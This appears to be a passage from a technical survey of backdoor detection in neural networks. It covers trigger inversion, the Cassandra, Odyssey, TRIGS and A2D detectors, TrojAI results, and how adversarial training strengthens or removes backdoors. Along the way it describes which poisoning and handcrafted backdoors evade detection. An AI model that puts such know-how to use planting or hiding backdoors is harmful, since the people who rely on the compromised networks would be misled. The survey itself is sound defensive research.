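The accuracies come from five-fold cross-validation, which trains the classifier on four-fifths of a collection and tests it on the rest, repeating this five times with a different fifth held out each time. The test networks are new to the classifier, but the same people made them with the same code as the training networks. An accuracy of 92% is therefore an estimate for other networks made the same way, and a defender who downloads a network from a stranger does not know whether it was made that way.

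Zhang and colleagues tested whether Cassandra transfers between trigger types. On MNIST, a classifier trained on one type was 90.0% accurate on the other, and 91.7% when they swapped the two. Accuracy with matching triggers was 93.3% and 91.7%, so the classifier had not simply memorised the trigger. However, the architectures, images and training procedure stayed the same. Fares and Nandakumar later reported weaker results for Cassandra on stealthier attacks.

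Training details unrelated to the trigger can greatly affect detection. In TrojAI's August 2022 object-detection round, Reese and colleagues found that detectors correctly classified 94% of the networks trained for fewer than four epochs (passes through the data), but only 75% of those trained for longer.

NIST's hidden test sets have the same limitation as cross-validation, because each round used the same design for its public and hidden networks. So NIST also tested detectors from rounds 2, 3 and 4 on networks from the other two rounds. One team's round 3 detectors did well on round 3 and poorly on the other two. Another team's detectors generalized better with each round, and some of its round 4 submissions also did well on round 2 and reasonably on round 3.

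### Odyssey: a shared direction without a trained classifier

A defender without example networks can look for a property that backdoors share and test for it directly. In *Odyssey*, Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020), some of whom also worked on Cassandra, looked for such a property in 3,460 networks that they trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. About half had backdoors, and the triggers were colour filters and 47 patterns placed at random positions. Some backdoors sent every class to one target, and others gave each class its own target.

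The Cassandra paper first used DeepFool to measure the average distance from clean images to the nearest decision boundary. In TrojAI's round 0, this distance was 5.73 for clean networks and 3.44 for backdoored ones. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, at 0.918 and 0.894. When each class had its own target, the distance in backdoored networks was 0.974, which was larger than in clean ones. Distance alone is therefore not a reliable sign of a backdoor.

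Edraki and colleagues then compared the directions of the DeepFool perturbations and reported that those for different images were more closely aligned in backdoored networks, as they would be if one direction led many images out of their class. But in backdoored networks with a single target class, the 100 most important directions accounted for slightly less of the total than in clean networks, which is not entirely consistent with closer alignment.

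The detector looks for the shared direction r by repeating

u = r + Σ tᵢ / ‖tᵢ‖

r ← ξ·u / ‖u‖

Here tᵢ is the DeepFool step that takes image i, already shifted by r, to the nearest boundary of the linearised network. Dividing by its length gives every image the same weight, and ξ sets the size of the result. The search stops when r changes the network's prediction on more than half of the images, or after ten rounds. The detector then adds r to other clean images and flags the network if it misclassifies more than a set share of them, usually half.

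Suppose there are four images, each 7 units from its nearest boundary, and ξ is 10. If all four steps point the same way, r moves every image 10 units towards its boundary, and all four cross. If the steps are at right angles to one another, u is twice as long as each unit step, so r moves each image only 5 units towards its boundary, and none of them crosses if the boundaries are flat.

The next table compares this detector's accuracy with that of Neural Cleanse and MNTD, which, like Cassandra, trains a classifier on example networks.

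| Networks | Odyssey | Neural Cleanse | MNTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 66.8% | 92.5% |
| TrojAI round 0 | 85.0% | 65.0% | 65.1% |
| TrojAI round 1 | 83.4% | 57.7% | 57.5% |
| TrojAI round 2 | 73.0% | 57.1% | 49.0% |
| TrojAI round 3 | 61.1% | not reported | 46.6% |

Odyssey was less accurate than Cassandra on rounds 0 and 1, but it did not require training a classifier. Users still have to choose its settings, and Edraki and colleagues used different ones for different datasets. The Neural Cleanse figures also show how much a baseline depends on how a team runs it, since Zhang and colleagues reported 74.0% for the same method on round 1.

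The worst result was on round 3, whose networks had been adversarially trained. Edraki and colleagues suggest that this training changes the shape of the decision boundary. They also had only five images per class to find the shared direction, compared with 40 in their own collection, so adversarial training may not be the only cause.

### TRIGS: a signature from every class

*TRIGS* (Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed, 2024) returns to training a classifier but replaces the universal perturbation with images made from noise. For each class, it computes one image that maximizes the class's logit and another that minimizes it, while keeping both fairly smooth. The signature of a ten-class network therefore consists of 20 images. Computing them requires no images from the network's training data.

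The images that lower the logits were more useful. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained on them had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.60 for one trained on the images that raise the logits. Hussein and colleagues call this surprising, because earlier work had concentrated on raising logits. A possible reason, based on their account of the method, is that including the trigger is an easy way to lower the logit of any class except the target, so the trigger can leave traces in nine of the ten images. Among the images that raise a logit, only the one for the target class would be expected to contain it.

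With 1,000 classes, the signature has 2,000 images. TRIGS can shorten it by calculating statistics across the images at each pixel, such as the minimum, median and standard deviation. The table gives the AUC of the full and shortened signatures and of MM-BD, the detector that looks for an unusually large gap between logits.

| Networks | TRIGS, all images | TRIGS, pixel statistics | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|---|
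| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.59 |

The ImageNet networks were vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small squares, while the others were convolutional. Hussein and colleagues believe that transformers may lack the large gap that MM-BD relies on.

The triggers in these tests were always different from those in the training networks. In a harder test on Tiny ImageNet, the defender and the attacker also trained their networks on separate images. The defender had 4–10% of the dataset and the attacker had half. Detection was still excellent when the defender had at least 6% and both sides used the same architecture. When the attacker used a different one, the AUC fell to between about 0.8 and 0.9. The defender trained 1,000 example networks. Using 250 worked almost as well,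 but using 100 could noticeably reduce performance.

This is better evidence than cross-validation that a learned detector can work on networks from another source. But both sides made their triggers in much the same way, as small random patches, so the test does not cover the case where the defender guesses the wrong type of trigger.

### TrojAI's verdict on trigger search

Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion and analysis of a network's weights were the programme's two dominant approaches. They call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach", especially in the later rounds with larger models. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when the defender had other models for comparison, but it performed worse on large, complex ones.

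The results for individual rounds are more mixed. In the image-classification round of September 2022, a simple classifier trained on network weights had an AUC of 0.99, while the trigger-inversion method listed for that round had 0.86. In the object-detection round of August 2022, which used two architectures and one dataset, both approaches reached 0.96. In the object-detection round of February 2023, which had more varied architectures and datasets, trigger inversion had an AUC of 0.93 and the weight classifier 0.52, about the same as guessing. Trigger inversion therefore had its largest advantage in the round with the most varied example networks.

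Some trigger inversion methods also needed example networks for training. TopoTrigger, one of the successful methods from the programme, searches for several possible triggers and gives their shape, colour and success rate to a trained classifier. Its accuracy rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of training networks.

Reese and colleagues note that trigger inversion can also be too slow to use. In the August 2022 round, detectors had ten minutes per network, but existing methods such as Neural Cleanse would have needed an average of 50 hours. One team reduced the time to a few hundred seconds by searching only the most suspicious pairs of classes and narrowing the set of detected objects during the search.

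## Attack to Defend: testing a model with attacks made on another

Attack to Defend (A2D), the 2024 method from Fares and Nandakumar, works with a small set of clean images and the suspect network's answers to images the defender sends. Cassandra and TRIGS can't be used with such limited access because they need the suspect network's weights and hundreds of example networks. In A2D, the defender attacks a network of their own, then checks how well the resulting images fool the suspect network. Like Cassandra, A2D relies on the expectation that a backdoored network is easier to attack than a clean one.

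### From a reference network to a score

A2D has four steps:

1. Train a reference network on clean images. In the main tests, this was a ResNet-18 trained on 2% of the suspect network's training set, or 1,000 images for CIFAR-10.
2. Attack at least 100 of those images with PGD, raising the limit ε until the reference network gets nearly all of them wrong.
3. Send the clean and the attacked images to the suspect network and measure its accuracy on each set.
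4. Compute the suspect network's sensitivity, and flag the network if this reaches a threshold.

Sensitivity is the share of its accuracy that the network loses:

S = (A_clean − A_attacked) / A_clean

Suppose a suspect network labels 90% of the clean images and 27% of the attacked ones correctly. Its sensitivity is (0.90 − 0.27) / 0.90 = 0.70. A weaker network whose accuracy falls from 60% to 18% gets the same score, because the formula divides by the accuracy on clean images. Fares and Nandakumar found that thresholds between 0.6 and 0.7 usually worked, so 0.70 is at the top of that range. With 100 attacked images, the score's sampling error is about 0.05, which is half the width of the range.

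The defender raises the limit ε until the same formula gives the reference network's own sensitivity as close to 1, usually at least 0.99. The resulting limits are very high. *Supplementary Material for Attack To Defend* (2024) gives an ε of 0.9 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3–0.6 for road signs, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Abad and colleagues used about 0.03 in their PGD experiments. A limit of 0.5 lets an attack turn any picture into uniform grey, for which no label is correct. PGD probably changed the pictures much less than the limit allowed, since most clean networks kept at least 30% of their accuracy on the attacked images. But A2D may partly measure a network's response to badly damaged pictures.

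Smaller changes also carry some information. When the reference network's sensitivity only had to reach 0.8, the limit fell to 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and 0.006 on road signs. Detection accuracy fell from 94.5% to 89.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.5% to 85.1% on road signs.

Preparing the attack took about 13 minutes, and testing a suspect network took a few seconds. The defender can reuse the same images on any number of networks trained for the same task.

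### Results on seven kinds of attack

Fares and Nandakumar trained 50 clean networks for each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and road signs. They also trained backdoored networks, using seven kinds of attack on CIFAR-10 and road signs and four on MNIST. They trained 50 networks each for patches and blends, and 20 for each other kind. They poisoned between 5% and 50% of each backdoored network's training images, choosing the rate at random.

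Three of the attacks are designed to be especially hard to notice. A label-consistent attack distorts images of the target class to make them hard to classify, then adds the trigger and keeps the correct labels. A wave attack also keeps the labels and adds a faint sinusoidal pattern. The third uses an encoder network to compute different invisible noise for each image.

The table shows A2D's accuracy and AUC beside the accuracy of Neural Cleanse and Cassandra.

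| Dataset and attack | A2D accuracy | A2D AUC | Neural Cleanse | Cassandra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 93% | 0.896 | 74% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, blend | 86.6% | 0.877 | 66% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, warp | 100% | 0.969 | 70% | 57.5% |
| CIFAR-10, input-specific | 95% | 0.862 | 70% | 62% |
| CIFAR-10, label-consistent | 95% | 1.000 | 50% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, wave | 100% | 1.000 | 90% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10, invisible noise | 100% | 1.000 | 50% | 55% |
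| Road signs, patch | 96.8% | 0.964 | 93% | 99% |
| Road signs, blend | 97.4% | 0.960 | 95% | 97% |
| Road signs, warp | 100% | 0.999 | 75% | 92.5% |
| Road signs, input-specific | 100% | 1.000 | 67.5% | 50% |
| Road signs, label-consistent | 95% | 0.979 | 50% | 50% |
| Road signs, wave | 95.5% | 0.951 | 55% | 50% |
| Road signs, invisible noise | 100% | 1.000 | 95% | 50% |

On MNIST, A2D's accuracy was between 94.6% and 100%.

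A detector that passes every network scores 50%, and the baselines got those scores mostly by doing this. FeatureRE, the trigger-inversion method that BAN also outperformed, scored 50% on label-consistent attacks in both colour datasets. MNTD and ULP, two detectors that learn from example networks, never exceeded 75% on either dataset. Cassandra did about as well as A2D on patches and blends. It failed on the subtler attacks, and Fares and Nandakumar attribute this to the absence of such attacks from Cassandra's training examples. A2D's clearest advantage is that it has no backdoored examples to overfit to.

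### Accuracies that conflict with the AUC

Some of these accuracies can't be right if they come from the same scores as the AUC. An accuracy of 100% means that every backdoored network scored above every clean one, which makes the AUC exactly 1. Yet Fares and Nandakumar report 100% accuracy with an AUC of 0.969 for warps on CIFAR-10 and 0.963 for input-specific triggers on MNIST. For input-specific triggers on CIFAR-10, A2D detected 90% of the backdoored networks without a false alarm, so its AUC should be at least 0.90, but they report 0.862.

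The two CIFAR-10 conflicts may arise because the accuracies and the AUC were computed on different sets of clean networks. A2D flagged 6.8% of the clean CIFAR-10 networks in the tests on patches and blends, and none in the tests on the other five attacks. One threshold applied to one set of clean networks would give one false-alarm rate, so either the threshold or the set must have changed. Passing every network scores 50%, which implies equal numbers of clean and backdoored networks, so the tests with 20 backdoored networks probably used 20 of the 50 clean ones. If the AUC used all 50, the conflicts could disappear, and the accuracies would make A2D look better than the AUC does.

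Fares and Nandakumar also chose the threshold that minimised false alarms. They do not mention using a separate set of networks to choose it, so they may have used the networks they were testing. They must also have had another criterion, because a threshold above every score would raise no false alarms but find no backdoors. The AUC is a safer measure of the detector's performance because it does not depend on the threshold. It still indicates a good detector, but on CIFAR-10 it is below 0.9 for three of the seven attacks.

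The supplementary material proposes a way for a defender who has the suspect network's weights to set a threshold without backdoored examples. The defender attacks the suspect directly at many values of ε and averages the sensitivities to get the adversarial sensitivity index, which Fares (2023) introduced in *Exploiting Differential Adversarial Sensitivity for Trojaned Model Detection*. The threshold is the highest index among several clean networks that the defender has trained.

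*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) sets its threshold in a similar way for models that summarise text. Its score has the same name as A2D's but measures how much a model's summaries shift when the input is altered without changing the meaning. Clean models averaged 3.0, and 95% of them scored below about 6.0. A threshold of 7.5 therefore left some margin, and it separated all the clean models from the poisoned ones.

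### Changing the networks, images and attack

The reference network's architecture made little difference. In the main paper, the defender and the attacker each used one of three convolutional architectures, and average detection accuracy was at least 92.8% for every combination. A different architecture sometimes worked better than a matching one. On CIFAR-10, attacks made on a VGG16 detected backdoors in ResNet-18s with 97.4% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for attacks made on another ResNet-18.

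A small test in the supplementary material used ten clean and ten backdoored vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with a ResNet-18 as the reference. All the backdoored networks scored above 0.7, and the clean ones scored much lower. The triggers were all blends, so it is unknown whether this holds for subtler attacks on transformers.

The choice of images mattered more. On road signs, accuracy was 77.5% with 50 attacked images and 96.9% with 100. In the main tests, the defender's images came from the suspect network's training set, which a stranger is unlikely to share. When the defender used images from outside that set, accuracy fell from 93% to 85% for patches on CIFAR-10 and from 95% to 80% for label-consistent attacks on road signs. For most other attacks, the change was five points or less. The defender had 2% of the test set, which is smaller than the training set, or about 200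 images for CIFAR-10, so having fewer images may explain part of the loss.

Replacing PGD with FGSM made the detector worse, mainly on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and trigger | Accuracy with PGD | Accuracy with FGSM | False alarms with FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 93% | 80% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10, blend | 86.6% | 77% | 24% |
| Road signs, patch | 96.8% | 92% | 2% |
| Road signs, blend | 97.4% | 94% | 2% |

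FGSM takes less compute, but A2D computes the attack only once, so the lighter computation is little reason to accept a 24% false-alarm rate.

Fares and Nandakumar also tested A2D on networks that diagnose tuberculosis from chest X-rays. Because this task has only two classes, they compared A2D with Xiang and colleagues' method. A2D was 80% accurate on blends, 87.5% on warps and 100% on input-specific triggers, while the other method was 75%, 50% and 50% accurate. Xiang and colleagues had obtained much better results with searches that matched the type of trigger, but they had no search for warps.

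A2D does not identify the target class or recover a trigger, but it can be used to choose which networks to repair. In one test, A2D flagged nine backdoored networks that Neural Cleanse had missed. Repairing them with Neural Cleanse's most suspicious trigger cut attack success from 94% to 10%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 97% to 86%.

### Whether the attacks use the backdoor

Fares and Nandakumar believe that adversarial attacks exploit the backdoor's path through the network. Their evidence is the neuron-overlap experiment, which compared the neurons that changed most under a patch trigger with those that changed most under an adversarial attack. The two lists tended to overlap more in backdoored networks than in clean ones. They measured overlap as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists of 10,000 neurons with 2,000 in common have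 an overlap of 2,000 / 18,000 = 0.11.

A simpler explanation could also account for the difference. In a backdoored network, both the trigger and the attack change the predicted class, so both should alter the neurons that determine the prediction. In a clean network, the patch usually doesn't change the prediction. The overlap could therefore be higher in backdoored networks even if the attack never used the trigger's path. Comparing two unrelated perturbations that both change a clean network's prediction would show how much overlap to expect from this effect alone.

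Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) studied the question layer by layer in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*. They subtracted the network's internal activations for clean images from those for the same images with the trigger, then averaged the differences to get a direction that represents the backdoor. Removing that direction from the weights of 33 networks cut average attack success from 97.7% to 6.7%, so the networks depended on it.

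Karayalçin and colleagues then attacked clean images using PGD with ε = 8/255 and compared the changes in activation with the backdoor direction. For warps and colour reduction, the images that reached the target class had moved along the backdoor direction by the middle layers. For patches, the similarity was weaker and appeared only in the final layers, and they attribute most of it to the images being classified as the target. The overlap experiment, which also used patches, had the same problem. They suggest that a PGD attack with a small limit can imitate an invisible trigger but not a visible one.

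A2D's attacks are also limited because they come from a network that was not trained on the trigger. In the 784-pixel toy example, with the clean model as the reference, an FGSM step of 0.1 computed on that model moves the backdoored twin's score 1.08 times as far as the clean model's. A direct attack would do the same, because all the weights have the same sign. In the version where the corner pixel feeds a unit that responds only above 0.5, a step of 0.1 has no extra effect. A step of 0.9, ignoring the limits on pixel values, activates the unit and adds 2.4 to the score. But the other 783 pixels add 35, so the backdoor causes very little of the change.

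In the supplementary material, attacking the suspect network directly gives an average accuracy of 96.5% across all 18 combinations of dataset and backdoor, compared with 97.1% for the transferred attacks. Direct attacks should do much better if finding the backdoor's path is essential. The results therefore suggest that backdoored networks in these tests were more fragile in general, and that A2D detected this fragility without needing to exploit the backdoor. The comparison is not conclusive, because the two versions use different scores and both accuracies are near the maximum.

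### Other reasons for a high score

An honest network can also be unusually fragile. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) give a formula for how well an attack transfers in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. For a small perturbation of L2 length ε computed on a reference network, the suspect network's loss rises by about

ε · ‖g‖ · cos φ

Here g is the suspect network's input gradient and φ is the angle between it and the reference network's gradient. If ‖g‖ is 2 and the cosine is 0.3, the loss rises by 0.6ε. Doubling either number doubles the effect, so even a network without a backdoor can get a high score if its gradients are large or resemble the reference network's. The formula is a linear approximation, so it is only rough at the large perturbation limits that A2D uses.

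Ordinary training choices change the size of the gradient. Demontis and colleagues trained networks to tell handwritten eights from nines and varied the weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Stronger weight decay gave smaller input gradients and fewer errors under attack. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) also found that attacked images from a dataset of faces transferred better when the target network's gradient on them was larger, regardless of how the attacker had made them.

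A2D might therefore flag a clean network that a stranger trained with little weight decay. The A2D tests provide little evidence about this risk, because the supplementary material lists only one set of training settings for most of the CIFAR-10 and road-sign networks. The exceptions are the networks for the label-consistent, wave and invisible-noise attacks, for which the team used a separate toolkit called BackdoorBench. On CIFAR-10, these three attacks have an AUC of 1, while the other four have AUCs from 0.86 to 0.97. If the clean networks came from the team's own training code, A2D may have partly detected the difference between the two toolkits. The road-sign results show no such pattern, so the toolkit difference cannot explain all the results. Testing A2D on clean networks trained with BackdoorBench under a range of settings would show how large the effect is.

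A backdoored network can also be less fragile than A2D assumes. The method assumes that the attacker poisons the training data, but someone who controls the finished network can edit its weights directly. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that networks backdoored this way classified PGD images 4–47% more accurately than networks backdoored by poisoning.

### Attackers who train for robustness

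An attacker who knows about A2D could try to make the backdoored network resist adversarial attacks. Fares and Nandakumar simulated this by adding a third term to the training loss, so the network had to classify clean images correctly, send triggered images to the target class and resist adversarial perturbations. Attack success fell sharply. They argue that the last two aims conflict, because poisoning pushes altered images towards the target class and adversarial training pushes them back to their original class.

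Adversarial training clearly conflicts with a backdoor whose trigger lies within the limit used in that training, such as faint noise. A bright sticker changes a few pixels by far more than that limit usually allows, so a network could in principle learn to ignore small changes and still respond to the sticker. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) includes adversarially trained networks with working backdoors in its tests.

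In a second experiment, the attacker started from an adversarially trained network and then poisoned it. A2D still detected 90–100% of the backdoored networks, but its false-alarm rate was 16% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on road signs, more than twice the rates in the main tests for the same triggers. The poisoning stage did not include adversarial training, so it may have removed much of the network's initial robustness.

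### Reference networks trained by the same recipe

A defender who knows how the suspect network was supposed to be trained can remove many of the differences not caused by a backdoor. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*. In their scenario, a consumer protection authority poses as a customer and orders a network from a training service, supplying the data and specifying the training settings. It then checks whether the service added a backdoor.

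The backdoors in this study are semantic, meaning the trigger is an entire category of images from outside the task. For example, a network might classify photographs of fruit and vegetables as horses. Trigger inversion therefore has no patch or pattern to recover. K-Arm did little better than guessing on most of these networks, and DF-TND, the data-free detector from the team behind DL-TND, labeled every CIFAR-10 network clean.

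The authority trains 14 clean networks and 14 backdoored ones with the same settings. It runs the same images through the suspect network and each clean one, and measures how much the suspect's logits differ from each clean network's. If the median difference is above a threshold, it rejects the suspect. Berta and colleagues set the threshold for each network using only the other networks.

One image set consists of PGD images made on the suspect network, with each pixel changed by at most 0.1. Making them requires the suspect network's weights, which A2D does not need. The table compares these images with unaltered test images. Each score is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, so guessing gives 0 and a perfect detector gives 1.

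| Networks | PGD images | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Imagewoof (dog breeds) | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| VGGFace2 (100 people) | 0.36 | 0.50 |

With 28 networks, one mistake changes the score by 0.07. The attack clearly helped on dog breeds, where the difference amounts to five networks, but had no consistent effect elsewhere. Most of the detection therefore came from the comparison with clean networks trained in the same way. The PGD images were less reliable when the service knew the method and trained its backdoored network to imitate a clean one. In that case, images designed to activate a class while looking unlike its normal members worked better.

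The procedure takes about 100 times as much computation as training one network, although the authority can reuse its networks for as long as the task stays secret. The test can still reject a network that has no backdoor. For example, a service that saved money by training for fewer epochs than agreed could fail. Berta and colleagues do not necessarily consider this a flaw, since the service would have cheated the customer anyway.

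## How adversarial training changes backdoors and their detection

A2D flags networks that are easily fooled by adversarial attacks, so it could miss a backdoored network that resists them. Adversarial training gives a network this resistance, but it also affects the backdoor itself. In some experiments it made the backdoor attack succeed far more often, and in others it removed the backdoor almost completely.

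In most of these experiments, someone trains their own network on data that an attacker has poisoned. Adversarial training teaches the network to keep its answer when an input changes slightly, but it covers only the changes that the adversarial attack used in training can make. A trigger is also a change to the input, but it may not be among those covered.

### Networks that became easier to backdoor

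Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained pairs of networks on the same poisoned data, one with ordinary training and one with PGD adversarial training. In their clean-label attack, they added a small patch to the bottom right corner of target-class images and left the labels unchanged. They poisoned 5% of the training images, which is half of the target class in a dataset with ten equal classes.

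| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

The same thing happened when the team changed the trigger. The next table gives attack success with ordinary training, then with adversarial training.

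| Change to the attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark instead of a patch | 84.2% → 90.9% | 13.4% → 46.8% |
| Patch that only removes blue | 33.5% → 72.4% | 1.1% → 16.4% |
| Smallest patch (one pixel on CIFAR-10, 7 by 7 on ImageNet) | 31.1% → 69.8% | 3.7% → 18.2% |
| Patch in a random corner | 31.4% → 95.1% | 3.4% → 63.5% |
| 1% of training images poisoned | 15.2% → 88.9% | 0.6% → 20.8% |

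Weng and colleagues also tried interval bound propagation, a training method that can be used to prove, for some images, that changing each pixel by no more than a set limit cannot alter the network's answer. On MNIST, the network had this guarantee for 84.1% of test images, yet the backdoor worked 92.4% of the time, compared with 36.3% after ordinary training. A network can have both the guarantee and the backdoor if the trigger changes some pixels by more than the limit.

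To explain the effect, the team compared the input gradients of the two kinds of network on ImageNet photographs. The adversarially trained network relied more on features people would recognise, such as an object's shape. A patch is also a strong, stable feature, and it always appears with the target class in the poisoned data, so a network that relies on such features will readily learn it.

Some results fit this explanation poorly. On CIFAR-10, adding denoising layers to an ordinarily trained network raised attack success from 64.1% to 99.6%, although the network's accuracy under PGD stayed at zero. On MNIST, a network with both denoising layers and adversarial training was 90.6% accurate under PGD, but the backdoor worked only 20.8% of the time. Robustness to PGD is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a large rise in attack success.

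The NeurIPS 2020 meta-review of the paper proposed that robust networks use different features from ordinary ones, and so pick up triggers that always appear with the correct class. This is a narrower claim than a general trade-off between two kinds of robustness.

The effect of adversarial training on a backdoor probably depends heavily on how the poisoned images are labelled. If a plane with a patch is labelled "plane", an ordinary network can already classify it from the plane, so training does little to make it rely on the patch. Adversarial training makes many of the plane's subtler features unreliable, because the adversarial attack can alter them. The attack cannot erase a strong patch, so the patch becomes a more useful clue. If the patch is instead on a ship labelled "plane", even an ordinary network has to use the patch to fit the label. Such backdoors often work nearly every time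 without adversarial training, so adversarial training can raise their success rate very little.

### A backdoor that adversarial training removed

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, found the opposite on MNIST. Their trigger was an X in the top left corner, and they gave the poisoned digits the wrong label. The X changed no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was also the limit for the PGD attack in their adversarial training. The table shows the results for target class 0.

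| Share of training images poisoned | 0% | 5% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, ordinary training | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Attack success, adversarial training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Robust training error | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.41 |

The results for the other nine target classes were similar, and attack success after adversarial training never exceeded 0.06. The clean test error rose only from 0.02 to 0.03 when up to 20% of the images were poisoned.

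The backdoor failed because the training data contradicted it. During adversarial training, PGD can add the X to a clean 7, and the network is still trained to output 7. A poisoned 7 with the same X is labeled 0. The network can't fit both labels, and there are more clean images than poisoned ones.

This conflict also reveals the poisoning. The robust training error in the table is the share of training images on which PGD can produce a wrong answer. Without poisoning, it was 0.09. If the network got every poisoned image wrong and did as well on the rest as it did without poisoning, the error would be 0.14 with 5% poisoning, 0.23 with 15%, 0.27 with 20% and 0.36 with 30%. The measured values are close to these, so the network seems to have learned almost none of the false labels.

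Manoj and Blum prove a general version of this result. Suppose the person training the network knows the set of possible triggers and can minimise the robust error over that set. With enough data, they will either get a network that resists the backdoor or see a robust error high enough to justify rejecting the training set. This test requires the training data and an estimate of the expected error, so it does not help someone who downloads a finished network. It also fails if the trigger lies outside the assumed set.

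### Matching the perturbation to the trigger

Both MNIST experiments used PGD with a limit of 0.3, but they differed in the labels and in the strength of the trigger. Manoj and Blum's cap on strength kept their X trigger within the range PGD could search, and Weng and colleagues describe no such cap. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) varied the conditions more systematically in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, and their results explain much of the disagreement.

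Gao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 images with several kinds of adversarial training. One used an L∞ limit on how far each pixel's value could change. Another, spatial adversarial training, moved pixels slightly instead of changing their values. Their 2023 journal version added more triggers, including faint sinusoidal stripes.

| Trigger | L∞ adversarial training | Spatial adversarial training |
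|---|---|---|
| Patch, correct labels | Attack success rises to 100% at a limit of 12/255, then falls to nearly 0% at 16/255 | Nearly 0% at the smallest limit tested |
| Blend at 10% strength | Nearly 0% at 4/255 | Still works at the largest limit tested |
| Sinusoidal stripes | Nearly 0% at 12/255 | Still works |
| Warp | Easily removed | Easily removed |

Weng and colleagues combined a patch with a moderate L∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Gao and colleagues also saw attack success rise in this range, but they call the earlier finding incomplete because it ignored the effect of larger limits. A limit of 16/255 is still a poor defence, because the network's clean accuracy was about 70%, compared with about 95% for an ordinary network.

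Spatial training reduced clean accuracy less. At its smallest limit, it cut the patch's success rate from 100% to 3% and left clean accuracy at 84%. Gao and colleagues suggest that moving the pixels distorts the patch, so the network can no longer depend on its exact appearance. Patches on wrongly labelled images were harder to remove. A larger spatial limit worked in most cases, but not when the attacker had poisoned 10% of the data.

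Simple arithmetic shows why the L∞ limit matters so much for faint triggers. Suppose the picture blended in as a trigger differs from the original photograph by 80 brightness levels at a typical pixel. At 10% strength, the blend moves that pixel by 8 levels. PGD with a limit of 4 can subtract 4 levels from the triggered image and add 4 to the clean one, which makes the two pixels identical. A trigger therefore needs to change pixels by more than about twice the limit to remain a reliable clue. A checkerboard patch easily does this at limits of 12 and 16, so the arithmetic does not explain why the patch stopped working at 16. At that limit, the network may have learned less from all its training images, including the poisoned ones.

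Random changes to the training images protected against backdoors much less than adversarial changes did. Gao and colleagues compared networks with similar clean accuracy and found that attack success with a blended trigger was 5% after L∞ adversarial training and 57% after training with random noise. With a patch trigger, it was 3% after spatial adversarial training and 45% after training with random distortions. The benefit therefore depends on choosing the changes with the gradient.

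Because a defender does not know the trigger in advance, one defense combines L∞ and spatial attacks in a single adversarial training procedure. Across seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, this cut average attack success from 97.2% to 2.4%, but also cut clean accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from about 76% to about 57%, and the attack that blends a random pattern into images still succeeded 23% of the time.

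The match between trigger and training is not the whole explanation. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports a backdoor based on a type of adversarial perturbation. Adversarial training did not reduce the backdoor's success on any of three CIFAR-10 architectures, although it made the networks much more robust to PGD.

### Adversarial examples that resemble triggered images

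Adversarial training can also repair a network that has already been trained. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Mu, Niu and colleagues, 2022) starts from an observation about untargeted attacks, which are designed only to cause a wrong answer. On a clean CIFAR-10 network, the attacked images were spread about evenly over the wrong classes, roughly 11% each. On networks backdoored with a warp, more than 40% were classified as the backdoor's target class, whichever class that was. The target class was also the most common result for patch, blend and sinusoidal-stripe triggers.

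Mu and colleagues suggest that the attack activates the same neurons as the trigger. They measured how far apart attacked and triggered images were in the features that enter the final layer. For warps, the average distance was 48 when the attacked images came from a clean network and 16 when they came from the backdoored one. For blends, the distances were 124 and 75. But as in the neuron-overlap experiment, some of the similarity may arise because the network assigns both kinds of image to the target class. Karayalçin and colleagues' layer-by-layer results suggest that this is the main reason for the similarity with patches but not with warps.

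The team also analysed a linear classifier whose attacker adds the same trigger P to ℓ training images. They proved a minimum for the share of an adversarial perturbation r that points in the direction of the trigger:

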